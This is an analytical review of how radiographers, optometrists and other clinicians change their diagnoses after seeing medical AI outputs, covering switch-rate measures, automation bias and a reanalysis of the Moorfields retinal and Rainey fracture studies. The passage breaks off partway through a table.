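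Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the older method, which ignores the first answer. The knee X-ray results show that this can be very misleading. By the public labels, about 398 of the students' 2,550 final answers (15.6%) agreed with a wrong model output, which the older method counts as over-reliance. But the students made only 59 harmful switches across all 50 images, so in at least 339 of those 398 cases, the student had already given the wrong answer before seeing the model's.

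### Two ways of following a model's errors

"Switching follows the model's errors" can mean that readers adopt the model's wrong answers. The evidence for this is the harmful rate alone, which is how often readers with the right diagnosis give it up when the model is wrong. The phrase can also mean that readers switch as readily when the model is wrong as when it is right. A harmful rate close to the corrective rate is evidence for that.

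How often clinicians adopt a model's errors does not show whether they respond differently when it is right. A radiographer who accepts 90% of corrections and 30% of misleading outputs adopts many errors but is clearly sensitive to whether the model is right. A colleague who accepts 5% of each adopts few errors but shows no such sensitivity. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow a recommendation from how well they can tell situations apart.

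In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measure the second meaning with a ratio, which for a yes-or-no task is the corrective rate divided by the harmful rate. A ratio of 1 means that people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, and a higher ratio means that they switch more often when it is right. When harmful switches are rare, one more or one fewer can halve or double the ratio, so it's best to report the counts with it.

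The ratio leads to a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was wrong on half of the reviews shown. Among those who saw the advice without an explanation, the corrective rate was 29.6% and the harmful rate was 28.1%, for a ratio of 1.05. These participants usually kept their first answer, and did so almost as often when the advice was right as when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, based on a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, which is 100% minus the harmful rate. When the model also highlighted the words that had influenced it, the corrective rate was 38.9% and the harmful rate was 30.6%, for a ratio of 1.27.

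Switching more often in the right cases is therefore not enough to show better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people followed AI advice more when it was split into its component parts than when it was fused into one recommendation. This increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people also overrode wrong advice less often.

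### The same gain from different behaviour

Suppose two groups of radiographers each complete 200 readings. In each group, the reader is initially wrong and the model is right in 40 readings, and the reader is initially right and the model is wrong in another 40. In the other 120, the reader and the model agree and nobody switches.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective switches | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
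| Harmful switches | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Net gain in right diagnoses | 8 | 8 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.7 | 5 |

Accuracy rises by four percentage points in both groups, so a study that reports only accuracy would show no difference between them. But Group A abandons 12 correct diagnoses, compared with two in Group B, and leaves 20 of its own mistakes uncorrected, compared with 30 in Group B. Which result is better depends partly on how the mistakes affect patients.

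The tie also depends on the mix of cases. With a worse model, there might be 20 chances to be corrected and 60 to be misled. If the readers kept the same rates, Group A would make 10 corrective and 18 harmful switches, a net loss of eight correct diagnoses. Group B would make five corrective and three harmful switches, still a net gain of two.

Researchers often apply McNemar's test to such data. It uses only the readings that changed between right and wrong, and checks whether the imbalance between the two directions is larger than expected by chance. The p-value is about 0.04 for Group B (10 against 2) and about 0.2 for Group A (20 against 12). The test assumes that readings are independent, which they aren't if one person does many of them. A significant result is evidence of a net gain, but not that the readers could tell when the model was wrong, because the test doesn't use data on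 whether the model was right.

Kim and Song (2025), in *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, provide real counts of this kind. Two endocrinologists, a rheumatologist and a surgeon read 500 photographs of the back of the eye without help. At least six weeks later, they read them again with software that displayed suggested diagnoses, probabilities and coloured overlays. The paper identifies the physicians by letter:

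| Physician | Improved readings | Worsened readings | Worsened, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 113 | 38 | 25% |
| S | 198 | 83 | 30% |
| C | 237 | 36 | 13% |
| Y | 203 | 32 | 14% |

Physicians S and Y improved on almost the same number of photographs, but S got worse on more than two and a half times as many as Y. A single figure for the benefit of AI would hide this difference. All four physicians improved on more photographs than they got worse on, which is good evidence that they did better the second time.

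Kim and Song did not split the counts by whether the software was right, so the counts don't show whether the physicians followed its errors. Some of the worsened readings probably have another cause. The software was right 84.5% of the time, so it would have been wrong on about 78 of 500 photographs, but physician S's readings got worse on 83. If both figures refer to the same photographs, S went from right to wrong on at least five that the software got right.

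All of these numbers may be unreliable because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The counts imply net gains of 75 to 201 photographs out of 500, or 15 to 40 percentage points, but the published gains are all close to 21 points. Accuracy rises from 82.8% to 91.1% in the abstract but from 43.9% to 64.7% in the results section. The scoring was also lenient. For an eye with one disease, an answer was correct if it included that disease, whatever else the physician listed. A physician who named every disease on the list would have been right about every diseased eye. Some of the improvement could therefore come from physicians naming more diseases per eye.

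### When reader and model are wrong in different ways

Because optometrists choose between many diseases, an optometrist and a model can disagree and both be wrong, which can't happen with a yes-or-no diagnosis. Suppose an optometrist diagnoses geographic atrophy, the model suggests wet macular degeneration and the patient has uncomplicated central serous retinopathy. If the optometrist adopts the model's answer, one wrong diagnosis replaces another. The switch is neither corrective nor harmful by the definitions above and affects neither rate, but it changes the referral from routine, which was right despite the wrong diagnosis, to urgent.

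In an experiment with five-option reasoning questions, where people can switch from one wrong answer to another, Bo and colleagues count any switch to a wrong suggestion as over-reliance. They reason that even if the first answer was also wrong, the advice didn't help and the person would have done better to think about the question. Their denominator is every case in which wrong advice differs from the first answer. Suppose readers receive such advice in 60 cases. They start with the right answer in 40 and switch to the wrong advice in 12 of them, and they start with a different wrong answer in the other 20 and also switch in 12. Schemmer and colleagues' harmful rate includes only the cases that started right, so it is 12/40, or 30%. Bo and colleagues' equivalent is 24/60, or 40%, so figures from the two methods are not directly comparable.

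A reader may also respond to the model by switching to a third diagnosis that differs from both their first answer and the model's. If the first answer was right, this switch is harmful even though the reader did not adopt the model's error. Researchers who record only whether each answer was right or wrong can't distinguish this from a switch to the model's wrong answer, so they need to record each diagnosis.

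If the answer is a number, such as the probability of a fracture, a reader can move part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight a reader gives to advice is 0 if they keep their original estimate and 1 if they adopt the advice in full. A radiographer who moves from 20% to 50% after the model gives 80% has a weight of 0.5. Whether that counts as a switch depends on the cutoff chosen for the weight. When Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar, 79.7% of answers counted as reliance if any real movement towards the advice was enough, but only 32.7% did if the person had to adopt it almost completely.

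Raees and Papangelis describe another extension, in which researchers score the model's explanation separately from its verdict. This would suit the radiography studies, where a correct verdict of "pathology" can come with a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the bone.

### Why some readers should simply look twice

In a before-and-after design, more than the presence of AI changes between the first answer and the second. The reader has had more time and another look at the image. Being asked "would you like to change your diagnosis?" may also suggest to the reader that the first answer was wrong. If weeks pass between the two readings, practice, memory and boredom can also affect the second answer.

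A radiographer who ignores the model can still appear to be good at telling right advice from wrong, simply because her own answers are inconsistent. If she has a 70% chance of diagnosing each of a set of difficult X-rays correctly on each look, whatever she said before, she will correct 70% of her wrong answers (the corrective rate) and change 30% of her right answers to wrong ones (the harmful rate). The ratio is 2.3, although her accuracy is the same both times. If she rethought only one case in ten, the rates would be 7% and 3%, with the same ratio.

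Readers sometimes change their answer just because they look at a case again, so researchers need a control group that reads each case twice without seeing the model's output. They assign readers to the groups at random and give both groups the same cases, the same interval between readings and the same question about changing their answer. They then use the hidden outputs to sort the control group's cases into those where the output could have corrected the reader and those where it could have misled them, and calculate corrective and harmful switch rates as they do for the other group. If these rates are 50% and 30% for readers who see the output, and 15% and 10% for the control group, the output accounts for 35 percentage points of the corrective rate and 20 of the harmful rate.

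Kim and Song had no such group, and their readers always used AI in the second reading. Baltay and colleagues partly addressed this problem by randomising the order of the sessions with and without AI, which were 28 days apart. By the panel's labels, the odds of a correct answer were about 24% lower in the second session. In a study where AI always came second, a drop like that would have made the AI look worse.

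They also checked whether filling in a checklist of features first, as students did in the AI session, had changed accuracy before any output appeared. Measured against the public labels, accuracy was 60.4% both at that point and in the session without AI, so the checklist probably doesn't explain the later gain. But students answered only once per image in the session without AI, so we don't know how many of the 243 switches they made after seeing the output would have happened on a second look anyway.

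### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Three psychological tendencies often serve to explain switching, and each predicts a pattern in the counts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to adopt its errors. If readers have this bias, both rates should be high and close together, with most switches going towards the model. A radiographer makes an error of omission by dropping a correct finding of a fracture because the model reported none, and an error of commission by diagnosing a fracture that isn't there because of the model's false alarm. Researchers can separate the two by splitting harmful switches according to whether the patient had the condition.

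But high rates don't prove that a reader failed to check. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a model's errors are random and impossible to detect, the most accurate policy is to always follow the model if it is better than the reader on average, and never follow it if it is worse. A careful reader with a model better than they are could therefore produce the same counts as a careless reader. A before-and-after design may also understate automation bias, because readers have to examine the image and commit to an answer before they see the output, whereas at work the output may be on the screen from the start.

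One published index sets a very high bar for automation bias. Casolin and colleagues give the formula, which comes from earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues:

automation bias = [H / (N − H)] × [(N − R) / R]

where H is the number of harmful switches, R is the number of misleading outputs that readers resisted and N is the number of all cases. A value above 1 indicates that the AI has a negative influence. The index exceeds 1 only if H is greater than R, which means a harmful rate above 50%. Group A in the invented example scores 0.39, although its readers gave up 30% of the right diagnoses that the model contradicted.

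Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point, in this case one's own first diagnosis. It predicts that both rates will be low, with few harmful switches but many missed corrections. Rainey and colleagues (2024) suggest it as a possible reason why reporting radiographers were so rarely willing to change their answers.

Algorithm aversion, which Bo and colleagues define as a tendency to distrust algorithmic agents, would also produce two low rates. The counts alone can't separate it from anchoring, but a second-look group, in which readers look again without AI, can help. If these readers rarely change their answers, anchoring is the more likely explanation. If they often do, but readers shown the model's output hardly ever switch towards it, aversion is more plausible. A more direct test would present the same advice to some readers as a colleague's opinion and to others as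 a model's output. Anchored readers should resist the advice whichever source they are given, while averse readers should resist it mainly when it is attributed to the model.

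## What optometrists did when shown ambiguous and wrong retinal diagnoses

None of the optometrists in the Moorfields experiment diagnosed the same scan twice, so Carmichael and colleagues could not count decision switches. The optometrists made 900 diagnoses, 300 in each of three formats: no AI, the retinal model's probabilities, and the probabilities with a segmentation overlay. They did best without AI, somewhat worse with the probabilities, and worse again with the overlay. The model probably misled them in a few cases, but the design allows other explanations for these differences.

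### Thirty optometrists and three sets of ten scans

The experiment ran online in July and August 2021, according to the description of its published data, *Quantitative data analysed for the paper titled "Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists..."* (2024). The 30 optometrists all worked at Moorfields, and none had used the model before. They took part in their own time and without reward, so the researchers limited each of them to 30 cases. The median time to finish all 30 cases was just under 45 minutes, but the fastest optometrist took 16 minutes and the slowest took three hours, so some were probably doing other things at the same time.

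For each case, the optometrists picked the most probable diagnosis from a list of ten, chose one of four referral levels and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers focused on the diagnoses because the right referral for a disease can vary between health systems and departments. The optometrists had basic training in reading the bars and the coloured overlay, but learned nothing about the model's accuracy until the end.

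Carmichael chose the scans from the 997 patients on whom the developers had tested the model, and divided them into three sets of ten. Optometrists always saw a given set in the same format. The sets matched in diagnosis and difficulty. For example, if one contained an eye with dry macular degeneration, so did the others, and a consultant confirmed that the eyes were comparable. Any comparison between formats is therefore between different patients, and its reliability depends on how closely the sets matched.

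The order of the formats rotated so that each came first, second and last for ten optometrists. The optometrists gave more right answers in their first ten cases than in their last ten (p = 0.041), and the rotation spread that decline evenly over the formats. It couldn't remove every effect of order, because there were only three sequences and each format nearly always followed the same other one. For example, a habit picked up from the overlays could have carried over into the next set.

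At its original error rate for referrals, the model would have made one or two errors in 30 randomly chosen patients. The experiment deliberately overrepresented wrong (20%) and ambiguous (40%) outputs, so it can't show whether the model would help optometrists in everyday practice.

### Answers with and without the model

The table shows how many diagnoses agreed with the reference standard. For diagnoses made without AI, the paper doesn't separate cases where the AI output, which the optometrists didn't see, was right from those where it was wrong.

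| | No AI | Probabilities | Probabilities and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all cases | 242 of 300 (81%) | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| Right answers where the model was right | not given | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| Right answers where the model was wrong | not given | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Same wrong answer as the model | not given | 58 | 53 |

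The 81% without AI is close to the 80% that Jindal and colleagues found for community optometrists with a photograph and an OCT scan. But the tasks were different, because half of the 52 cases in Jindal's study concerned the optic disc, where the main disease is glaucoma, and a third were healthy.

On the cases with AI, the model's leading diagnosis was right 70% of the time, so copying it every time would have been less accurate than the optometrists were alone. With the probabilities, the optometrists' accuracy was between their unaided level and the model's. With the overlay, it was slightly below both.

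The difference between no AI and the probabilities was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the three cases of epiretinal membrane. The overlay made a clearer difference (p = 0.011 against the probabilities alone, and below 0.001 against no AI). But these tests compare totals per optometrist, so they address whether another 30 optometrists would show the same pattern on the same scans, not whether the pattern would hold for another ten scans per format. Each scan contributed 30 answers, and the gap between no AI and the probabilities is only 18 answers, so one badly matched scan could have produced it.

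The overlay made the optometrists less likely to give the model's diagnosis. They agreed with it in 257 of 300 answers when they saw only the probabilities, and in 227 when they also saw the overlay. Agreement fell mainly where the model was right, from 95% to 83%. Where the model was wrong, it fell from 64% to 59%, which is within the range of chance (p = 0.236). This is not the pattern expected if the overlay had helped them catch the model's errors. Their confidence was about the same in all three formats.

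### Did the optometrists copy the model's mistakes?

When the model and the optometrist were both wrong, they usually gave the same wrong diagnosis, in 58 of 65 answers with the probabilities alone and 53 of 60 with the overlay. If the optometrists had spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong options, only about seven of the 65 would have matched.

Optometrists' errors are not spread that way, however. A scan with a faint membrane has two plausible diagnoses, "normal" and "epiretinal membrane". An optometrist who doesn't choose the one in the reference standard will nearly always choose the other, and the model's error will usually be the same one. Copying the model would produce a high rate of matching errors, but so would scans that suggest one obvious wrong diagnosis.

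The answers without AI are the best available check, because nobody could copy the model there. The model had processed those scans too, and the optometrists simply didn't see the results. Suppose that the set without AI had seven right outputs and three wrong ones, like the other two. Even if the optometrists gave 210 right answers on the seven, they must have given at least 32 on the other three to reach 242. With the probabilities on the screen they gave 25. The loss is larger on more realistic assumptions, as this calculation from the published totals shows:

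| Assumed right answers without AI, hidden output right | Implied right answers without AI, hidden output wrong | Change with probabilities, model right | Change with probabilities, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 of 210 | 32 of 90 | −11 | −7 |
| 199 of 210 | 43 of 90 | 0 | −18 |
| 180 of 210 | 62 of 90 | +19 | −37 |

In the middle row, right outputs made no difference, and wrong ones reduced accuracy on the cases concerned from 48% to 28%. In the bottom row, right outputs helped considerably, and wrong ones did twice as much damage as in the middle row. Every row has the same overall drop of 18 answers, so the total can't show which row is closest to the truth. For the overlay, the loss on the model's errors could be as small as two answers (30 against 32).

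This analysis assumes seven right outputs and three wrong ones, but the paper's methods and results disagree on the share of wrong outputs. If the set without AI had eight right outputs and two wrong ones, and the optometrists had done exactly as well on it as they did with the probabilities, they would have given about 244 right answers, close to the actual 242. One fewer wrong output in that set would therefore explain the whole drop from 81% to 75%, even if no optometrist had followed the model into an error.

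Seven to three is still the likelier split, because the researchers tried to match both the diagnoses and the model's outputs across the sets. The model probably caused some of the shared errors, but the number could be from a handful to a few dozen, and the estimate is based on three scans per format. The 25 right answers might be split evenly, with about eight for each scan, or nearly all be for one scan. The dataset doesn't resolve this, because it gives only the confidence ratings case by case. For right answers and agreements with the model, it gives each optometrist's totals.

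In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, 45 trainee and expert ophthalmologists graded 120 photographs of the back of the eye as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. At least a week later, they graded the photographs again with AI judgments, 30% of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Deliberate errors needn't fall on difficult photographs, so a doctor who repeats one is more likely to have got it from the AI than a doctor who repeats an error the AI made on its own.

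The ophthalmologists were right 48.4% of the time without AI. With AI, they were right 63.9% of the time when the AI was correct and 47.9% when it was wrong. Correct AI judgments clearly helped, while wrong ones seem to have done little net harm. This is some reason to doubt that the model caused most of the errors that the Moorfields optometrists shared with it.

This isn't a strong reason, though, because the 48.4% covers all 120 photographs, not just those later shown with a wrong judgment, and any benefit from practice would hide some of the harm. The ophthalmologists also began with a wrong answer more than half the time, so wrong judgments could turn a smaller share of their answers from right to wrong than they could for the optometrists, who were right in four cases out of five.

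### A trace of membrane and a few pockets of fluid

To find out why accuracy had fallen with the overlay, Carmichael and colleagues went back through the matched scans and found two groups of three with an obvious difference. Each scan had 30 readers, and these are the numbers who gave the right answer:

| Reference standard | No AI | Probabilities | Probabilities and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28 | 29 | 23 |
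| Dry macular degeneration | 29 | 29 | 19 |

In the normal eye, the overlay coloured a few small areas on the surface of the retina dark blue, the colour for epiretinal membrane. The model's diagnosis was "normal", but seven optometrists diagnosed a membrane. The matched eye, shown with only the model's probabilities, had very similar bright areas in the same layer, and all but one of the optometrists called it normal.

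The eye with dry macular degeneration had small dark spaces in the retina above a patch of wasted tissue. The researchers describe these as pseudocysts, which look like pockets of fluid, and the overlay coloured them light blue, the colour for fluid. It also marked a neighbouring pigment epithelial detachment, where the layer beneath the retina has lifted. Fluid and a detachment together suggest wet macular degeneration, and 11 optometrists chose that diagnosis although the model had diagnosed the dry form. The matched eye without an overlay had more pronounced detachments, so if anything it looked more like wet disease, but 29 of 30 optometrists diagnosed it as dry.

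When the model was right, the optometrists gave 25 fewer correct answers with the overlay than without it. These two eyes account for 16 of those, and the remaining five scans account for the other nine. Carmichael and colleagues chose the two eyes because the gaps were large, so the effect of a typical overlay is presumably smaller. Some of the gap may also reflect differences between the patients, since nobody read the same scan with and without the overlay.

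The optometrists who gave these 18 wrong answers saw the right diagnosis on the screen and rejected it. Most of them had probably followed advice from another part of the same model, but in a table sorted by whether the model's diagnosis was right, they appear to have ignored good advice. A score based only on the diagnosis can't fully measure whether people follow a model's errors when its output conflicts, because it records only one of the two things they could have followed.

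Wrongly diagnosing a harmless membrane leads at worst to an unnecessary hospital visit. Calling dry macular degeneration wet usually turns a routine referral into an urgent one, which takes an early appointment from someone who may need it more. Both mistakes err on the side of caution. Missing real fluid is more serious, because the patient could lose their sight, but two eyes are too few to show how often an overlay would prevent that.

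### Why the overlay and the diagnosis disagree

The model's first network produces the overlay, which marks any trace of a feature, even a harmless one. The second network produces the diagnosis. It learned from the judgments of Moorfields experts, who had considered each feature in the context of the whole case, so it could learn that an otherwise ordinary retina with a few specks of membrane is usually diagnosed as "normal". Carmichael and colleagues describe this as the difference between detectable and clinically significant pathology.

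The second network reached its diagnosis of "normal" from a map that included the membrane, so the overlay is not independent evidence against the diagnosis. But an optometrist who sees the membrane in dark blue beside the word "normal" could easily take the overlay for a second opinion, and may well think the diagnosis missed the membrane. The colour doesn't show how serious the membrane is, because a thick one that distorts the retina and a harmless trace are both dark blue. The name attached to a colour may also matter. Optometrists look for fluid in wet disease, so they may give a small dark space more weight once the overlay labels it as fluid.

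Carmichael and colleagues recommend that any additional display should agree with the diagnosis. This would probably have prevented the 18 wrong answers. But a conflict between the two is sometimes the only visible sign that the diagnosis is wrong, and a display that always agreed would hide it. Marking traces as such, for instance with a paler colour, would keep the warning and remove some of the false alarms, although the experiment didn't test this.

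It is arguable whether the 18 answers were mistakes. The researchers accept that even retinal specialists could conceivably diagnose a membrane in the normal eye and wet disease in the other. If those diagnoses counted as right, the optometrists would have 222 right answers with the overlay and at most 226 with the probabilities alone. Nearly all of the harm from adding the overlay would disappear, but the gap between either format and the answers without AI would remain.

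These mistakes are common even without AI. In the HERMES trial, Sharma and colleagues found that 53.6% of wet macular degeneration diagnoses in the standard referral pathway were false positives (the figure and its confidence interval are consistent with 15 of 28). There were none when hospital specialists reviewed the scans remotely. If community optometrists responded to the overlay as some of the Moorfields specialists did, they would make more of these false positives.

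Overlays don't always change what clinicians conclude. In *Impact of AI-enhanced three-dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment*, Kortuem, Zarranz-Ventura and colleagues (2026) had reviewers judge whether wet macular degeneration was active, from scans with and without automatic segmentation. The segmentation did not significantly change their assessments (p = 0.229). Agreement between reviewers was also similar, at 0.416 with segmentation and 0.402 without, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

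The difference in task may explain the contrast with Moorfields. All the patients in that research already had a diagnosis of wet disease, so the reviewers would have been looking for fluid anyway. The Moorfields optometrists had to choose among ten diagnoses, so a patch of colour could lead them to consider a disease they otherwise wouldn't have.

Overlays can also look very useful if researchers measure only detection, but finding a feature more often helps only if the reader also knows when it is unimportant. Ophthalmology Management's *AI Assistance in Identifying Retinal Disease Biomarkers in OCT Scans* (2026) reports a conference paper by Jacob Pichelmann of the company RetInSight and Reena Chopra of Topcon Healthcare. Human graders searched 112 OCT scans for four features, once alone and once with AI reports, and the reports improved detection by 42%. Two of the features were dark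 spaces within the retina and pigment epithelial detachments, both of which the overlay marked in the eye with dry macular degeneration.

### What the counts reveal about ambiguous outputs

The paper by Carmichael and colleagues reports no separate result for ambiguous outputs, despite its title. The counts still let us put an upper limit on the harm some of those outputs did. Each AI set had four ambiguous outputs. One of them probably had a wrong leading diagnosis, in which case the other three had a correct one.

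With the probabilities alone, the optometrists gave 11 wrong answers on the seven cases where the model was right. Three of those cases were ambiguous, meaning the chart had more than one tall bar, though the tallest was right. Even if all 11 wrong answers were on these three cases, the optometrists were right on them 79 times out of 90, or 88%, so a strong second candidate doesn't seem to have confused them much. For the overlay, the same calculation gives a minimum of 54 out of 90, which is too low to support the same conclusion.

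The experiment can't show whether optometrists recovered more often from an ambiguous error than from a clear one, which would be more useful to know. Probably only one ambiguous output in each set had a wrong leading diagnosis, and the paper combines it with the two plainly wrong ones. Ambiguity might help because an optometrist who sees 48% for one disease and 44% for another has much more reason to recheck the scan than one who sees 95%.

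Carmichael and colleagues think the score with the overlay was low mainly because many of the scans were themselves ambiguous. This fits the two eyes described above, in which the overlay drew attention to features that specialists could interpret in more than one way.

### Research since the experiment

Carmichael and colleagues ran the study remotely, so they couldn't watch participants make decisions. They called for future studies to use observation or detailed interviews, which could show, for example, whether the seven optometrists who diagnosed a membrane had noticed it before looking at the overlay.

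Carmichael has since completed a doctorate on the subject and presented a related case study, *Translating Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support Systems into Practice* (2024), at a human-computer interaction conference. In an interview for OT's *Optometrist awarded NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI* (2025), Carmichael said the thesis combined qualitative and quantitative research on how optometrists use OCT, how accurate their referrals are, and how AI influences their trust and behaviour. A central aim was to design tools that fit into clinical work and support optometrists' judgment without replacing it. The interview gives no new figures on how often optometrists change a diagnosis.

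Other researchers have recorded such changes, though not specifically among optometrists. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a newer retinal model and an experiment in which clinicians made a preliminary decision and could revise it after seeing the model's output. When their first decision disagreed with the model's top prediction, trainees changed it 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. These rates suggest that clinicians can often be swayed by a model's diagnosis even after they have committed to an answer.

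Many of the revisions didn't lead to the right diagnosis. The researchers classify 23.3% of cases as "ineffective revision" and argue that these still had practical value because the clinician took another look. That is true only if the second look leads to something useful, such as a further test or a colleague's opinion. In another 3.5% of cases, participants resisted a wrong suggestion. The researchers take this as evidence that they did not follow the model blindly, but that depends on how often the model gave a wrong suggestion to participants who had started with the right diagnosis. If this happened in 4% of cases, they resisted nearly every time, but if it happened in 20%, they usually gave in.

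## Whether radiographers' switches follow the model's errors

In the 2025 study by Rainey and colleagues, 94 students and qualified radiographers gave diagnoses before and after seeing the model's output. The study could therefore record decision switches, which the Moorfields experiment could not, but its published results are group averages. On average, readers moved much further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The small shift towards wrong answers could be chance, and part of the large shift towards right answers may come from a change in the question.

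### Three examinations, often on a phone

Each participant read three randomly drawn examinations in a survey designed to take about 15 minutes. For each image, participants first said whether it showed pathology, then saw the heatmap over it and answered again. They could not return to earlier images until the end of the examination, when they saw all the images again and answered for the examination as a whole. They were then shown the model's verdict, with its percentage, and answered for the whole examination again.

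Rainey and colleagues compared radiographers' answers for individual images with their final answer for the whole examination. They left out the whole-examination answer given just before the model's verdict, so both the question and the feedback changed between the answers they compared.

Because of pandemic restrictions, readers used their own devices. Forty used a phone, 40 a home computer and only three a diagnostic workstation. Some also dropped out, leaving 245 of a possible 282 final answers, so the averages before and after the verdict describe slightly different groups of readers.

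### Why the model did so badly

The model was a ResNet-152, a standard image network with 152 layers. Each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes it possible to train a network with so many layers. The network had learned general visual patterns from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before the researchers trained it on MURA.

The model seems to have worked well on X-rays from MURA. In the 2024 study, Rainey and colleagues used what appears to be the same model, and its output matched the majority view of reporting radiographers on 26 of 30 MURA examinations (86.7%). On the Australian hospital's X-rays, it was right on 12 of 21 (57.1%). *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) describes this as "little better than chance". With only 21 examinations,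 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 78%, and the model could have done noticeably better or worse on the rest of the hospital's 268 examinations.

The drop most likely occurred because the new images came from a different hospital, with different equipment and patients. Faulty training labels may also have contributed. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) reports an expert review of MURA images, which found that 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease had been labelled abnormal. The model therefore learned from many arthritic joints labelled as normal, though most of the fracture labels were sound. Metalwork could be another factor, because a network can score well on MURA by detecting plates and screws, but the 2024 study excluded examinations with metalwork and the model still did well.

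Developers still use MURA, and *MSK-LLaVA* (2026) describes a model tested on both it and newer datasets that label fractures specifically. Commercial fracture software is much better than the model in this experiment. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 80–86% and a specificity of 93–96% for RBfracture in 1,500 patients. But the software's sensitivity for the wrist and hand was 75% at one hospital and 91–94% at the others, so performance can still depend on the hospital.

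### Accuracy at each stage

Rainey and colleagues calculated the percentage of right answers for each examination and then averaged these percentages:

| Examinations | Unaided | After heatmap | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.2% (printed as 52.2%) | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| With pathology | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
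| Without pathology | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The paper gives unaided accuracy on all examinations as 52.2%, but this is probably a misprint. Combining the figures for right and wrong outputs gives 54.2%, as does combining the figures for examinations with and without pathology. Using 54.2% instead changes the heatmap's effect on accuracy from an apparent, very slight gain to a slight loss.

The text gives 12 examinations on which the model was right and nine on which it was wrong, but the averages are consistent only with 13 and eight. The paper's table of statistical tests also implies 13 and eight. One examination seems to be counted as wrong in the description of the model and as right in the analysis. With so few wrong outputs, this could noticeably affect the result.

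For examinations with pathology, the text gives accuracies of 65.85% unaided, 57.62% after the heatmap and 72.35% after the verdict. These differ from those in the table because they are midpoints between the student and qualified averages, which gives the smaller qualified group as much weight as the larger student group. In both sets of figures, accuracy falls after the heatmap and rises after the verdict. Both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.015 and p = 0.013, respectively).

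When the model was right, accuracy rose significantly between the unaided answers and the verdict (p = 0.007). Rainey and colleagues report no significant change when it was wrong. That comparison rests on eight examinations whose individual accuracies varied widely, so it is consistent with either no loss of accuracy or a considerable one.

The harm appears smaller in the raw counts than in the averages. When the model was wrong, 148 of 255 unaided answers were right (58.0%), compared with 52 of 92 after the verdict (56.5%). This is a fall of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.8 in the averages. The paper misprints 255 as 225, which would make the fall about nine points.

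The total of 52 right answers also doesn't match the separate counts for students (26) and qualified radiographers (22), which add up to 48. Using 48 would make the fall about six points. Where the model was right, the gain is 13 to 15 points whichever figures we use.

### Did readers adopt the model's wrong answers?

Readers' accuracy fell by 4.8 points where the model was wrong, which is the study's main evidence that they adopted its errors. Of that fall, 3.5 points came after readers saw the heatmap but before they saw the verdict, and only 1.3 points came after the verdict. Even with a wrong verdict and its percentage on the screen, readers were right 57.5% of the time.

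The fall after the heatmap doesn't require anyone to have followed the model. Suppose that the heatmap merely unsettled readers, and they reversed some of their answers at random. If their accuracy was a and they reversed a share s of their answers, their new accuracy would be

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

Random reversals pull accuracy towards 50%, so they do most damage where readers started well above it. With s set at 16%, the formula comes close to all four results:

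| Examinations | Unaided | Expected from random reversals | Observed after heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.5% | 49.2% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.4% | 58.8% |
| With pathology | 62.7% | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| Without pathology | 47.8% | 48.5% | 48.6% |

The heatmap could therefore have lowered accuracy on the model's errors just by making people doubt themselves. The fit doesn't prove this, because s was chosen here to match the data and the four rows are two ways of dividing the same examinations. Random reversals can't explain the rise from 49.2% to 62.6% after correct verdicts, so the verdict, or the change of question that came with it, must have done more than cause random reversals.

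Other readers have followed wrong advice far more closely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only 45.5% when it suggested a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

### Did they switch as readily when the model was wrong?

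After all the feedback, readers' accuracy had risen by 13.4 points where the model was right and fallen by 4.8 points where it was wrong. The gain wasn't larger because readers had more room to improve, since they started with wrong answers on 51% of the readings where the model was right and with correct answers on 62% of those where it was wrong.

If readers switched only towards the model, these changes would mean a corrective rate of about 26% and a harmful rate of about 8%. Readers would then have been more than three times as likely to accept a correction as to give up a right answer, and it would be fairly clear that their switches did not follow the model's errors.

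But readers can also switch away from the model. A reader who abandons a right answer despite a right verdict cancels out a corrective switch in the average. The table shows two invented patterns, both scaled to the 245 final answers, that produce almost exactly the published averages:

| | Switches only towards the model | Switches in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, wrong to right | 21 of 78 (27%) | 31 of 78 (40%) |
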